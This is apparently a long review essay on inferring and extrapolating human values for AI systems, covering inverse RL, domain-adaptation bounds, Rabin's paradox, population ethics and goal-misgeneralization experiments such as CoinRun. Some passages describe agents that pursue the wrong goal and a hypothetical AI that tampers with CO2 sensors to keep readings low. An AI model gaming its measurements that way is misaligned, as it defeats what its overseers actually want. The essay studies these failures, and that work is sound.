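In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study a person who faces many tasks. They divide her reward into a known part specific to each task, such as a bonus for parking the car, and an unknown part that stays the same across tasks, such as her wish to be courteous to other drivers. A learner can never identify the unknown part by watching her in a single task, but it needs very few tasks if it can design them itself.

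The method is a binary search for the unknown rewards, which lie between −1 and 1. The learner sets the reward of one reference state to 0. In each task, the person can stay in a state forever or leave for the reference state, and the learner adds a known bonus or penalty for staying. If she stays despite a penalty of 0.5, the state is worth at least 0.5 to her, and if she leaves, it is worth at most 0.5. Each choice halves the remaining range, so seven tasks are enough to find the value to within 0.01. Each demonstration shows her choice in every state, so the number of tasks needed doesn't depend on the number of states.

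The search closes in on the point where she is indifferent. By the seventh task, staying and leaving differ in value by at most 1/64. In the noisy-rationality model with α set to 1, she would choose the better option at most 50.4% of the time. Amin and colleagues assume that people never make mistakes, which is least plausible for the questions this method relies on. A rule of trusting only easy choices would exclude those questions.

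Another theorem covers tasks that arrive in any order, even one picked by an adversary. The learner proposes a policy for each task, and if it falls short of the best policy by more than a tolerance ε, the person demonstrates the best one. Each correction shrinks the region that contains the remaining candidates for the person's values. With d unknown values, the learner makes at most 2d(d+1) ln(4√d/ε) mistakes. For ten unknown values and a tolerance of 0.1, that is 1,064. Any algorithm's worst-case number of mistakes grows at least in proportion to d, while the limit for this algorithm grows slightly faster than d², so a better algorithm may be possible.

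This guarantee covers unfamiliar tasks, but it limits only how many mistakes the learner makes, not when it makes them. A learner could get through thousands of easy tasks without a correction and then fail on the first hard one. The person also has to notice the failure and know what the learner should have done instead. Amin and colleagues say that a failure she doesn't notice arguably shouldn't count as a mistake. That is reasonable for parking a car, but in cases that are hard to check, unnoticed mistakes are the main worry.

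### Low average error and bad decisions

Even one mistake in the learned reward can lead to a very bad choice if the learner looks for the option with the highest learned reward. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) studies how a reward function's average error relates to *regret*, which is how far the resulting policy falls short of the best one.

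Suppose 1,000 actions are equally common in the data. The best has a true reward of 0.9, and a dangerous one has a true reward of 0. A learned reward function is exactly right about the other 999 actions but gives the dangerous one a reward of 1. Its average error is 0.001, but a machine that picks the action with the highest learned reward will pick the dangerous one every time, with a regret of 0.9, the largest possible.

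Fluri and colleagues prove that a low enough average error guarantees low regret, but how low depends on the data. For any fixed average error above zero, regret can still be high under some realistic data distributions. In the example, the dangerous action can beat the best one only if the errors on those two actions add up to at least 0.9. Each action makes up a thousandth of the data, so any average error below 0.0009 is safe. If the dangerous action made up only a millionth of the data, the safe level would be about a thousand times lower. If it never appears, as can happen when the data cover only easy cases, no level is safe.

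When developers train a language model to score well on a reward model, they often penalize it for moving too far from its starting point. The penalty limits how strongly training favors answers that the reward model overrates, but Fluri and colleagues prove that similar problems can persist.

### A bound on errors in hard cases

*Domain adaptation* is the study of learners that train on one distribution of cases and face another. A spam filter, for example, may learn from the mail of current users and then sort the mail of a new one. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound on how often such a learner will be wrong. To apply it here, let the training cases be easy choices and the new cases hard ones, and let a rule h pick one of two options in each. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the class that the learner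 considers satisfies

error on hard cases ≤ error on easy cases + D/2 + s + λ

- The error on easy cases is how often h gives the wrong answer to them. The learner can estimate this from its labels.
- D/2 measures how differently the two kinds of case separate the rules. For each pair of rules, take how often they disagree on hard cases and how often they disagree on easy ones. D/2 is the largest difference between those two rates. Estimating it requires hard cases but not their answers, because it depends on whether two rules agree and not on which is right.
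- The sampling term s allows for error in estimating D from m unlabelled cases of each kind. It equals 4√((2v log(2m) + log(2/δ))/m), where v, the *VC dimension*, is the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way. If v is 10, m is a million and δ is 0.05, s is about 0.07.
- λ is the lowest total that any single rule in the class achieves when its error on easy cases is added to its error on hard cases.

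Nobody can estimate λ without labels on hard cases. Suppose the rules in the class all give the same answers, and those answers are right in every easy case. Then the error on easy cases and D are both 0. λ is 0 if the shared answers to the hard cases are also right, and 1 if they are all wrong. The easy labels and the unlabelled hard cases are the same either way, so the learner can't use them to tell whether λ is 0 or 1.

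A larger class of rules is more likely to contain one that is right everywhere, which would make λ small, but it also makes D larger. If the class contains two rules that agree on every easy case and disagree on every hard one, D/2 is 1, and the bound allows an error rate of 100%. *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (2021) makes a similar point about a sharper version of the bound. When λ is 0, that version only guarantees that the error on new cases is at most the error on the training cases plus the difference between the two errors, which is always true.

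So if the class is small, we have to assume it contains a good rule, and if it is large, we need some other reason to expect the learner to find one. Other bounds also depend on quantities that can't be measured without labels from both domains. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019), for example, replaces λ with the distance between the correct answers in the two domains. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) concludes that a term of this kind, which can't be estimated, appears to be inevitable.

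A learner with the right inductive bias might well make no errors on hard cases, even when the upper bound on its error rate is 100%. The theorem only shows that success on easy cases, even with plenty of unlabelled hard ones, can't guarantee that the learner will do well on hard cases. Testing it on labelled hard cases can show how well it does, and 100 trustworthy labels on randomly chosen hard cases are enough to estimate its error rate with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points.

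### Sampling requirements from a whole population

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, apply the idea of testing on a random sample to what people want from a machine, which they doubt any single measure of success can capture. If one driving situation in 1,000 is a hazard, a model that errs in 1% of ordinary situations and 50% of hazards has an average error of about 1.05%. A model that errs in 2% of ordinary situations and 1% of hazards has an average error of about 2%. The first model is far more dangerous, even though its average error is lower.

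Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua instead propose a large population of requirements, each with its own way of scoring errors, its own distribution of cases, and a threshold for acceptable performance. One requirement might be to stop fully at stop signs, and another to avoid rare hazards. Once a system meets a requirement, doing better on it can't make up for failing another. Alignment then becomes a question of whether a system that meets the requirements it trained on generalizes to the rest. They call this *Aligned-PAC learning*, after "probably approximately correct" learning theory, which studies how well a learner does on new examples from the distribution it trained on.

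Their first theorem shows how to check a finished system. For each requirement, take the amount by which the system's average loss exceeds the threshold, or 0 if it doesn't, and square it. The *misalignment gap* is the average of this number over the whole population minus its average over the training requirements. To estimate the gap to within ε, with a probability of failure of at most δ, an evaluator samples N fresh requirements and tests the system on k examples of each, where

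N = 8 ln(4/δ)/ε² and k = 1/ε, both rounded up.

For an error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05, ln(4/δ) = ln 80 ≈ 4.382, so N is 3,506 and k is 10. The evaluator also makes 3,506 draws from the training requirements, with repeats allowed, and tests 10 new examples for each draw, bringing the total to 70,120 examples. Each of the two averages can be off by 0.05. Half of that allows for chance in which requirements were drawn, and half for judging each one by only 10 examples.

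The number of requirements doesn't depend on the system's size or how its developers trained it, as long as nobody uses the test results to change it. But an error of 0.1 is large here because the measure squares violations. If losses run from 0 to 1 and a system met every training requirement but exceeded every threshold in the population by 0.3, the gap would be only 0.09, which the test couldn't reliably distinguish from zero. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes about 350,000 fresh requirements and 70 million examples. A second estimator in the same paper saves examples only when ε is much smaller than 0.01, because the total number of examples it needs grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε³. The number of requirements must grow with 1/ε² for both estimators.

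A pass-or-fail test needs less data. Suppose an evaluator samples 60 requirements, tests 35 examples of each, and accepts the system only if it passes all 60. A system that exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on over 10% of requirements has at most a 5% chance of passing. But a good system that only just meets some of its requirements can fail by bad luck.

Both tests need requirements sampled from the whole population, and easy-only data don't supply them. For example, in a construction that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua use in another proof, the system always meets half of the requirements in a population. On the other half, the acceptable loss is 0 and the system errs with probability p. If training happened to include only requirements from the half it always meets, the gap is p²/2, which can be anywhere from 0 to 0.5. The training data contain no information about the size of the gap.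 If the requirements it always meets are the easy ones, sampling 3,506 more easy requirements would show no gap, even if the system got every hard case wrong.

With a proper sample, about half of the fresh requirements would be hard, and somebody would have to score the system on them. Scoring a few thousand hard requirements may be manageable when "hard" means high-stakes, since people can often say what a car should do in a dangerous situation. It is much less manageable when people can't check the answer or don't agree on it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how many requirements a system must train on before it can be expected to meet the others, and how to build a population that faithfully represents what people want. They suggest an AI agent could propose requirements and look for missing ones, but note that it might have the same blind spots as the system it is testing.

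## What human choices and moral judgments show about extrapolation

Economists often infer people's attitudes to risk from small bets, which are easy choices because little is at stake and the odds are simple to work out. But extrapolating from them to large bets can lead to absurd conclusions, and philosophers have found similar problems with moral judgments.

### From small bets to large ones

Suppose Alice can flip a coin to win $110 or lose $100. She would gain $5 on average, but many people would turn the bet down. *Expected utility theory*, the standard economic model of choice under risk, usually assigns a utility to each level of total wealth and assumes that people choose the option with the highest average utility. If an extra dollar matters less to Alice the richer she is, winning $110 may add less utility than losing $100 takes away, in which case she would turn down the bet.

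In *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000), the economist Matthew Rabin proved that this explanation has an absurd consequence. If Alice would refuse the bet at every level of wealth, she must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, even a billion dollars. To see why, we can count the last $100 she owns as 1 unit of utility.

1. She refuses the bet now, so her next $110 is worth at most 1 unit.
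2. If she were $110 richer, she would still refuse, so the $110 after that is worth at most as much as the $100 just below it. That $100 is the top part of the first $110, where dollars matter least, so it is worth at most 10/11 of a unit. By the same argument, each further $110 is worth at most 10/11 as much as the one before.
3. The sum 1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + … is 11, so no win is worth more than 11 units.
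4. The first $100 she loses costs 1 unit, and the second costs at least that, because dollars matter more when she is poorer. After losing $200 she would still refuse the bet, so losing a third $100 costs at least as much as winning back $110 would be worth. On average, those 110 dollars matter at least as much as the dollars in the first $100, so the third $100 costs at least 1.1 units. In the same way, every later $100 costs at least 1.1 times as much as the one two before it.
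5. Losing $1,000 therefore costs at least 2 × (1 + 1.1 + 1.21 + 1.331 + 1.4641), or about 12.2 units, which is more than any win can make up for.

The result doesn't depend on what Alice would do with unlimited wealth. Someone with $290,000 who would refuse this bet at every wealth level between $100 and $300,000 would also refuse an even chance of losing $2,000 or winning $12 million.

A machine that used this model to learn Alice's values from small bets would advise her to reject an even chance of winning a billion dollars or losing $1,000. As in the example of happiness and autonomy, the easy choices alone don't determine the hard ones, but here the model's assumptions supply an answer, which is wrong.

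### Which assumption fails

Many economists, including Rabin, think the mistake is to attach utility to total wealth. People may instead judge each bet by its gains and losses and give losses more weight, which is called *loss aversion*. If losses count double, Alice refuses the original bet, because a loss of $100 outweighs a gain of $110. But she accepts an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any amount over $2,000.

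Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues (*Resolving Rabin's paradox*, 2020) tested this explanation with 77 students in Rotterdam, 88% of whom refused an even chance of winning €11 or losing €10. Some economists had attributed such refusals to the way people misjudge probabilities, so the researchers measured this tendency in each student and adjusted the odds to cancel it out. After the adjustment, 87% still refused.

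They then described the same outcomes in two ways. In one version, a student received €11 and could risk €10 of it to win another €11. In the other, the student received €1 and chose between a sure €10 and a bet paying €21 or nothing. In both versions, playing safe left the student with €11, and betting left them with €22 or €1. But 78% played safe in the first version, where the bad outcome looked like a loss, compared with 62% in the second, where it didn't. That gap supports loss aversion, though it is fairly small, and most students played safe even in the second version.

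Replacing expected utility with another theory may not help if the new theory still defines outcomes as total wealth. Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, showed that arguments like Rabin's also apply to a broad class of alternatives to expected utility. Bleichrodt and colleagues object that the proof relies on an unrealistic assumption about how people treat the other risks in their lives.

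Loss aversion gives sensible answers about large bets, but a learner would still have to decide whether it is a value or a mistake. Most economists consider it irrational to let the description of an outcome change a choice, according to Bleichrodt and colleagues. If those economists are right, most people get Alice's bet wrong, and the bet would be a poor source of labels even though it is small, simple and easy to check.

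The premise that one person would refuse a small bet at every level of wealth may also be false. Harrison, Lau and colleagues (2017) point out in *Small Stakes Risk Aversion in the Laboratory* that economists had inferred it from refusals by different people, who may have different attitudes to risk. They gave 590 American students choices between a sure sum and a bet worth slightly more on average. The estimated chance that a student would take the sure sum was 68% when it was $15, and 33% when it was $135 and the possible gains and losses were similar.

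In *Asset Integration and Attitudes to Risk*, Andersen, Cox and colleagues (2016) gave 220 Danish adults the same kind of test but found no significant drop in caution as the sure sum rose. They also compared the choices of 442 Danes with official records of their wealth, which averaged about $463,000. On average, the Danes chose as if only about $3 of that wealth counted.

This makes the American result harder to interpret. An extra $120 would barely change the choices of a student who judged bets by total wealth. The change in the students' behaviour is evidence against Rabin's premise, but it also suggests that they were not judging bets by total wealth.

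Palacios-Huerta and Serrano (2006), in *Rejecting small gambles under expected utility*, defend the standard model by arguing that the absurd results arise only at levels of risk aversion that the evidence doesn't support. For example, if Alice had $100,000, she would refuse the original bet only if gaining $1,000 made each further dollar worth roughly 60% less to her. Hardly anyone's values change that fast, so the model implies that she should take the bet. Their argument makes the theory more plausible as advice, but it doesn't explain why 88% of the students in Rotterdam refused a similar bet.

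Economists noticed the problem because they were confident that it would be foolish to refuse to risk $1,000 for an even chance at a billion dollars. Small bets alone would not have exposed it. The choice about the large bet is hard in the sense that its stakes are high, yet people's judgment about it deserves more trust than their judgment about the small bet.

### Judgments made in good conditions

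The philosopher John Rawls also lets judgments about different cases correct one another. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he starts from *considered judgments*, which people make in conditions that favour good judgment. He sets aside judgments people make hesitantly, when upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from a particular answer. Rawls thinks we can be confident that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust, but we are much less sure how a society should distribute wealth and authority. He looks for principles that fit the confident judgments and can guide us on the uncertain ones.

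Rawls's method is a form of value extrapolation, but it selects judgments mainly by the state of the person judging, not by how simple the case is. His test would reject a judge's view of a lawsuit involving a company in which she owns shares, even if the case were simple. But it wouldn't catch an error that people make calmly and confidently.

Rawls also allows principles to overturn the judgments they came from. If a principle explains many of our judgments but conflicts with one, we may revise the principle or give up the judgment, adjusting both until they fit together. He called the result *reflective equilibrium* and left open whether different people would reach the same one. A machine following this method would treat its labels as provisional, so it would need a way to tell whether a surprising conclusion is a discovery or a reason to reject the principle.

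### Where moral principles come apart

In *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, Alexander compares moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area, because the theories agree in ordinary life and diverge in extreme cases. Several lines share a route between Balboa Park and West Oakland, so a passenger travelling between those stations can take any of them. After West Oakland, one line goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Alexander jokes that utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, should ultimately fill the universe with rats on heroin, while religious moralists should have everyone sing praises inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

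These are caricatures, and many utilitarians would describe their ideal world differently. Moral theories also disagree about some ordinary matters, such as eating meat. But Alexander's account of his own intuitions doesn't depend on the caricatures. He wants to follow all the lines at once, which is possible only while they share a track. Once they split, every direction repels him because it leads away from something else he values.

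Alexander adds that this is a problem only for people who, like him, think morality depends on our conception of it. If there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks, people should simply do what is right. But a machine that learns from human judgments would still need a way to find those facts when the judgments conflict.

Population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people in them, provides a more rigorous example. The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved a series of theorems in which plausible principles contradict each other. One of the simpler ones combines four principles:

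- **Quality.** Some population of people with excellent lives is at least as good as any population, however large, in which every life is barely worth living.
- **Addition.** If everyone who exists becomes better off, and new people with lives worth living are added, the result is at least as good as before.
- **Equality.** If a few people are well off and enough others are badly off, it would be at least as good for everyone to have the same welfare, slightly above that of the worse-off group.
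- **Dominance.** If everyone in one population has the same welfare, and it is higher than anyone's in another population of the same size, the first population is better.

To see the contradiction, let a welfare of 100 stand for an excellent life, and 1, 2 or 3 for a life barely worth living. Suppose population A below satisfies the quality principle.

| Population | People and their welfare |
|---|---|
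| A | 10 billion at 100 |
| B | The same 10 billion at 101, plus 10 trillion others at 1 |
| C | 10.01 trillion at 2 |
| D | 10.01 trillion at 3 |

By the addition principle, B is at least as good as A. By the equality principle, C is at least as good as B. (If 10 trillion extra people are not enough for this step, a larger number will be.) By the dominance principle, D is better than C. So D is better than A, but the quality principle implies that A is at least as good as D.

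Some philosophers give up the quality principle and accept that D is better, which Derek Parfit called the *repugnant conclusion*. Others reject the addition principle, or deny that A, B, C and D can be compared in a chain like this. None of these answers has won general agreement, and Arrhenius's other theorems show that weaker principles also lead to contradictions.

Many value functions fitted the easy choices between happiness and autonomy, but no ranking of populations fits all four of these principles. A machine that learned them would have to break at least one, and the principles don't determine which. However, the contradiction arises from applying all four to populations of any size, so the theorem does not show that people's judgments about familiar cases conflict. Someone could accept all four principles for populations the size of a village and reject one of them for populations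 of trillions.

Unfamiliar cases can also separate things that people are used to valuing together. Stuart Armstrong gives the example of a humanlike species that someone has engineered to strongly want to be slaves, but not to enjoy it. Slavery as we know it frustrates people's wishes, makes them miserable and denies them equal standing, so anyone who cares about any of these has a reason to oppose it. With the engineered species, respect for their wishes favours letting them serve, while concern for equality favours freeing them. One could disregard their wish because someone engineered it, but human wishes also come partly from genes and upbringing people didn't choose.

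Most people would presumably agree that nobody should create such beings, but that doesn't settle how to treat them if they exist. Armstrong thinks our past values give no clear guidance and that we would have to develop new ones. Discussing a similar problem on AXRP, he suggested that people might prevent such cases from arising. His example was a surviving population of Neanderthals, who would make it less clear who has human rights. Prevention avoids the need to extrapolate, but it works only if people foresee the case and can stop it.

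### Whether values have one right extension

The theorems in the previous section assume there is a true reward function for the learner to find. But people's values may not be complete enough to determine a right answer in every hard case.

Some philosophers think that reflection would lead people to agree on moral questions. Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that fully rational people would converge on the same answers about what to do. Part of his evidence is that people once disagreed deeply about slavery, workers' rights and democracy, and moral argument helped to produce wide agreement. Armstrong gives a similar example. The Americans who wrote that "all men are created equal" did not intend to give women the vote, but he thinks that the principle led fairly directly to women's suffrage.

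This history is encouraging, but it is weak evidence for convergence. People who accept the current view will tend to see the path that led to it as progress, and they would probably have said the same about a different path. Armstrong doesn't believe there is a true essence of human values to discover. He thinks that if people gave up the idea of legal equality and rebuilt it from their instincts about fairness, they might end up with something quite different.

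The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises other doubts in *On the limits of idealized values*. He examines the view that you should value whatever an idealized version of you would value, such as one who knew all the relevant facts and had thought about them for a very long time. This view had been roughly his best guess about the nature of value, but he came to think it could not provide an authoritative standard.

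There are many ways to idealize a person, and they may lead to different values. Alice might study philosophy before or after she meets people from other cultures, and she might reflect for a thousand years or a million. If the results differ, something has to determine which version of Alice counts. Asking an idealized Alice is circular, because we would first have to choose which one to ask. We could ask the present Alice instead, but that would give her opinions about how to reflect much more authority than her opinions about what matters.

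Carlsmith imagines choosing between the world that a vastly enhanced version of himself would like best and a world of happy puppies. The enhanced version might want something he can't understand, but he can see for himself why the puppies are good. He also thinks that defining value by what an enhanced self would want makes people too passive. A person can't always try to work out who she would become, because part of her task is to decide who to become. She can choose how much authority to give the results of different kinds of reflection, and the facts don't determine that choice.

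These objections don't rule out a modest kind of idealization. When Alice is exhausted, she can sensibly put off a decision until she has slept, and then until she has read about the subject. Each small step seems safe to the person taking it. But where she ends up may still depend on the order of the steps, because an early one could strengthen one of her conflicting desires and weaken another.

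Nobody has reflected on the scale these arguments describe, so nobody knows whether such reflection would converge. Armstrong thinks a unique answer may not be necessary. People don't know the ideal balance between liberty and freedom from pain, but he believes a wide range of balances would produce very good worlds. The aim would then be to reach one of those worlds and avoid the terrible ones.

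Armstrong suggests combining several extensions of a value, for example by adding the logarithms of their scores. Like the cautious rule that compares lowest scores, this strongly penalizes outcomes that any extension scores close to zero. For example, an outcome that two extensions score at 0.9 and 0.01 would lose to an outcome that both score at 0.2. He describes this method as a placeholder. It fails if one extension scores suffering as good and another scores it as bad, because no outcome does well on both. It may not help with the engineered species either, since no arrangement could both keep them as slaves and give them equal standing.

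## Experiments in which the training data fit more than one goal

Philosophers use thought experiments to separate things that usually go together, such as respect for people's wishes and concern for their equality. Computer scientists can run a similar test on a machine. They train it on cases in which two features always occur together, so a goal based on either one earns a perfect score, and then test it on cases in which the features no longer occur together. They can tell from its behaviour in the test which feature it was following, which they could not tell from its training scores.

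### A coin at the end of every level

The best-known example uses CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to measure how well agents perform on new levels. A character starts at the far left, dodges obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward only by collecting a coin at the far right. Agents learn the game by *reinforcement learning*: they try actions and come to favour those that lead to more reward.

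In these levels, getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end amount to the same thing. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the hazards, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call it *goal misgeneralization* when an agent's skills carry over to a new situation but it uses them to pursue the wrong goal. This can be more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent can do more damage.

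The researchers gave the agents the correct reward function, but the goal was still ambiguous because the coin was always at the end of the level during training. The agents did not have to infer the reward from people's choices, so such choices can't explain the ambiguity.

Besides "go right", the training data fit the goal "reach the end wall". Each agent had one part that picked actions and another that estimated future reward. Across 950 images from the game, the estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall passable. The estimate was highest just in front of the wall, but the agent went through the wall and kept moving right all 114 times it got there. Training had produced a different wrong goal in each part of the agent, so someone who examined only the estimates would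 have mispredicted its behaviour.

Another experiment removed position as a clue. An agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape. Its training fit either goal, and Langosco and colleagues count the choice as a mistake only if the agent was meant to collect lines.

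The two goals don't have to match perfectly. In a third game, an agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting keys was a good way to earn rewards. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

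### How much variety is enough

A little variety in training can fix the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels (about 2,000), the agents became much better at pursuing it. More variety helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins scattered over only the last 20% of each level could find coins anywhere.

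Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese in the top right corner of a maze, then tried placing the cheese at random within larger and larger regions around that corner. The agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

These results are encouraging because a small share of revealing cases did what a huge number of ordinary ones could not. But the researchers knew which correlation to break because they had created it. Outside the laboratory, people may not notice a correlation until it has caused errors. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the example of X-rays of collapsed lungs, many of which show a thin drain used to treat the condition. A standard classifier can learn to look for the drain, and it then does worse on patients who haven't been treated yet.

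### Value extrapolation as a procedure

Stuart Armstrong's approach is to have the machine find the ambiguity itself. Franklin and colleagues, who include Armstrong, imagine an AI system whose goal is to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, as measured by a network of sensors. Applied to this case, value extrapolation has three steps:

1. The system notices that the concepts behind its goal no longer fit. At first, low readings go with low carbon dioxide. Once the system is able to tamper with the sensors, the two can come apart.
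2. It generates several extensions of the goal that match the old data. "Keep the readings low" and "keep carbon dioxide low" both do.
3. It chooses among them, either by asking people which one they meant or by acting conservatively, in a way that does acceptably on all of them.

The second step is difficult because many extensions match the old data. On AXRP, Armstrong described images that show one handwritten digit above another. In the labelled images, either both digits are zeros or both are ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. But any curve or stroke of either digit would also be enough to sort the images, so there are hundreds of candidate rules.

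Armstrong argues that new images, even without labels, show which distinctions matter. If many of them have a zero above a one, the learner needs to separate the top digit from the bottom digit. If many combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another, the learner needs to separate the halves. The new images reduce hundreds of possible rules to a few that give different answers in practice, but they don't show which of those is right.

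The interviewer, Daniel Filan, raised a harder case. Suppose a person's values can be extended so that they always want a high bank balance, or so that they want a low one once the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length. Both extensions fit everything the person has done so far. Armstrong would ignore the second unless the person had said or done something to suggest the change. That is sensible, but it depends on a human judgment that the length of a blockchain is irrelevant to what people want.

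Armstrong also expects the right extension to be fairly easy to find. If people train an AI system on videos of happy people, the goal that fits best is to make more such videos. He believes that the goal of making actual people happy would rank not far below it, because, for a system that understands the world, human happiness is a much simpler explanation of the videos than, say, stock prices. The system's trainers could then rule out the first goal and get roughly what they wanted. He calls this a strong belief that he has not proved.

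### Diversify and disambiguate

Lee and colleagues turned the last two steps into an algorithm for sorting data into classes. In their example, the labelled photos show cows on grass and camels on sand, so a learner could succeed by recognising either the animal or the background. The algorithm also uses unlabelled photos from the new setting, which include cows on sand and camels on grass.

The first stage, *diversify*, trains a neural network with two or more *heads*, which share most of the network but give separate answers. Training minimises a weighted sum of three penalties:

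- The first is for wrong answers on the labelled photos, so every head has to fit the training data.
- The second is for *mutual information* between the heads' answers on the unlabelled photos, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about another's.
- The third, which is optional, is for giving an unexpected mix of answers on the unlabelled photos. It stops a head from calling nearly everything a cow.

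Rewarding disagreement would work less well than penalising mutual information, because a head that gave the opposite of another head's answer to every unlabelled photo would disagree as much as possible while relying on the same feature. If all four combinations of animal and background are equally common in the unlabelled photos, a head that recognises animals and a head that recognises backgrounds agree half the time, and their mutual information is 0. Two identical heads, or two opposite ones, have mutual information of 1 bit, the maximum.

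The method is better suited to features that become unrelated than to features that only occasionally conflict, as many values do. Suppose 90% of the unlabelled photos still show cows on grass or camels on sand, with all else balanced. The animal head and the background head then agree 90% of the time, and their mutual information is about 0.53 bits, so the penalty pushes the network away from the pair of heads it is supposed to find.

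In the second stage, *disambiguate*, the algorithm finds the unlabelled photos on which the heads disagree most, gets labels for them, and keeps the head that classified the most correctly. A single labelled photo, such as one of a cow in the desert, can be enough to choose between the heads.

Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on pictures of birds. In training, every waterbird appeared against water and every landbird against land. They measured each method's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. Their algorithm scored 82.4%. Two ordinary networks trained separately scored 34.8%, and using extra labels to pick the better of the two raised that only to 36.0%, because both had learned roughly the same thing. With only 4 labels from the new setting, their algorithm also beat two methods that retrained a network on 128 labels.

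However, the method did worse than an earlier one on a set of celebrity photos in which the misleading feature was a strong but imperfect guide to the correct label. It scored 55.0% on the worst group, while the earlier method scored 81.1%. The earlier method reached that score only when tuned with labels that identified the groups. When the researchers tuned both methods on average accuracy instead, the earlier one fell to 40.6% and the newer one stayed at 55.0%.

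### Returning to the coin

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to the game. After normal training, the agent explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without receiving any reward. An algorithm called ACE compared what the agent saw on these levels with what it had seen before, and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the end and one for getting the coin. A person picked the right function by looking at two images, each showing a situation that one of the functions scored highly. The agent then practised on the new levels with that function as its reward.

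A "prudent" version received no human answer and maximised the average of the two functions. The researchers tested every agent on 50,000 new levels.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple program that always moves right | 55.5% |
| Agent with normal training only | 59.1% |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.4% |
| ACE agent after one human answer | 71.7% |

The first row matters because an agent that ignores the coin often runs into it by accident. Normal training added less than 4 percentage points to that accidental rate, and Armstrong and colleagues think the gain came from avoiding monsters and lava. With one human answer, the gain was 16 points. In one level, the ACE agent turned back for a coin that the ordinary agent left behind.

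This is good evidence that an agent can extend a goal without new rewards, but the paper's claim to have solved the CoinRun problem is too strong. The agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels, and the score does not distinguish deaths and dead ends from pursuit of the wrong goal. Unlike the ordinary agent, the ACE agent also had 100,000 steps of practice on the new levels, which may explain part of the difference. ACE is proprietary, and the paper does not explain how it generates its candidates, so other researchers cannot tell whether it would find the right ones in a more complex environment.

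The prudent agent's result shows that a compromise can help even when nobody answers. But an average is less cautious than Armstrong's sum of logarithms, because with an average, complete success on one goal and complete failure on the other score the same as half success on both.

### Somebody has to know the answer

In CoinRun, one bit of information from a human was enough to choose between two candidates. If each answer halved the list, ten answers would be enough to choose among about a thousand. The procedure therefore needs few answers, but they have to be right, and they concern cases outside the training data. The argument that labels on easy choices can't settle hard ones doesn't apply here, because the procedure adds labels for some hard choices.

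In these experiments, the hard cases are hard only because they are unfamiliar to the learner. It has never seen a cow in a desert, but people can easily recognize one. The method is much less reliable when people are unsure of the right label. Lee and colleagues usually asked for 16 labels. Suppose, for example, that two heads disagree on all 16 cases, one of them is always right, and people answer correctly 60% of the time, with independent errors. The algorithm will then keep the better head about 79% of the time.

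The algorithm also selects the cases where the heads disagree most for labeling, which, for values, may be the ones people find hardest to judge. A better rule might select cases where the candidates disagree but people agree, such as the lopsided choices between happiness and autonomy, though those left many trade-offs unsettled. In the case of the species engineered to want servitude, a machine could easily generate the candidates, but nobody has a trusted answer to use in choosing between them.

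Lee and colleagues describe one way to choose a head without labels from the new setting. They trained a network on images that paired a handwritten digit with a photo of a car or truck. Maps of the pixels that mattered to each head showed that one relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle. Anyone who knows that the task is about vehicles can pick the right head from a single training image. However, that knowledge is a normative assumption about which feature matters, and people would need to agree on it. They would also need to recognise what each head relies on. This is harder when the feature is autonomy than when it is a vehicle.

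### Values and superficial features in language models

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applied the same design to language models and to values. It paired values with superficial features of AI assistants, such as formal or informal language. Six of the values are duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, including justice, keeping faith and not harming others. The other five, including tradition and security, come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. A language model proposed candidate features, and the researchers kept 20 pairs of them that human raters saw as shallow, neutral and widely applicable.

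In one test, a user chooses between AI assistants for legal work. The user always picks an assistant that avoids causing harm and gives frequent updates over one that corrects past errors and gives few updates. The language model gets several of these choices as examples, then has to predict the user's choice between an assistant that avoids harm but gives few updates and one that corrects errors and gives frequent updates. The model predicts the first if it follows the value, avoiding harm, and the second if it follows the superficial feature, frequent updates.

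The benchmark has 400 combinations of values, features and settings. The researchers tested each combination with 5, 20 and 40 example choices in the prompt, asking 10 test questions each time, for a total of 12,000 questions for each of nine models. The models received no further training.

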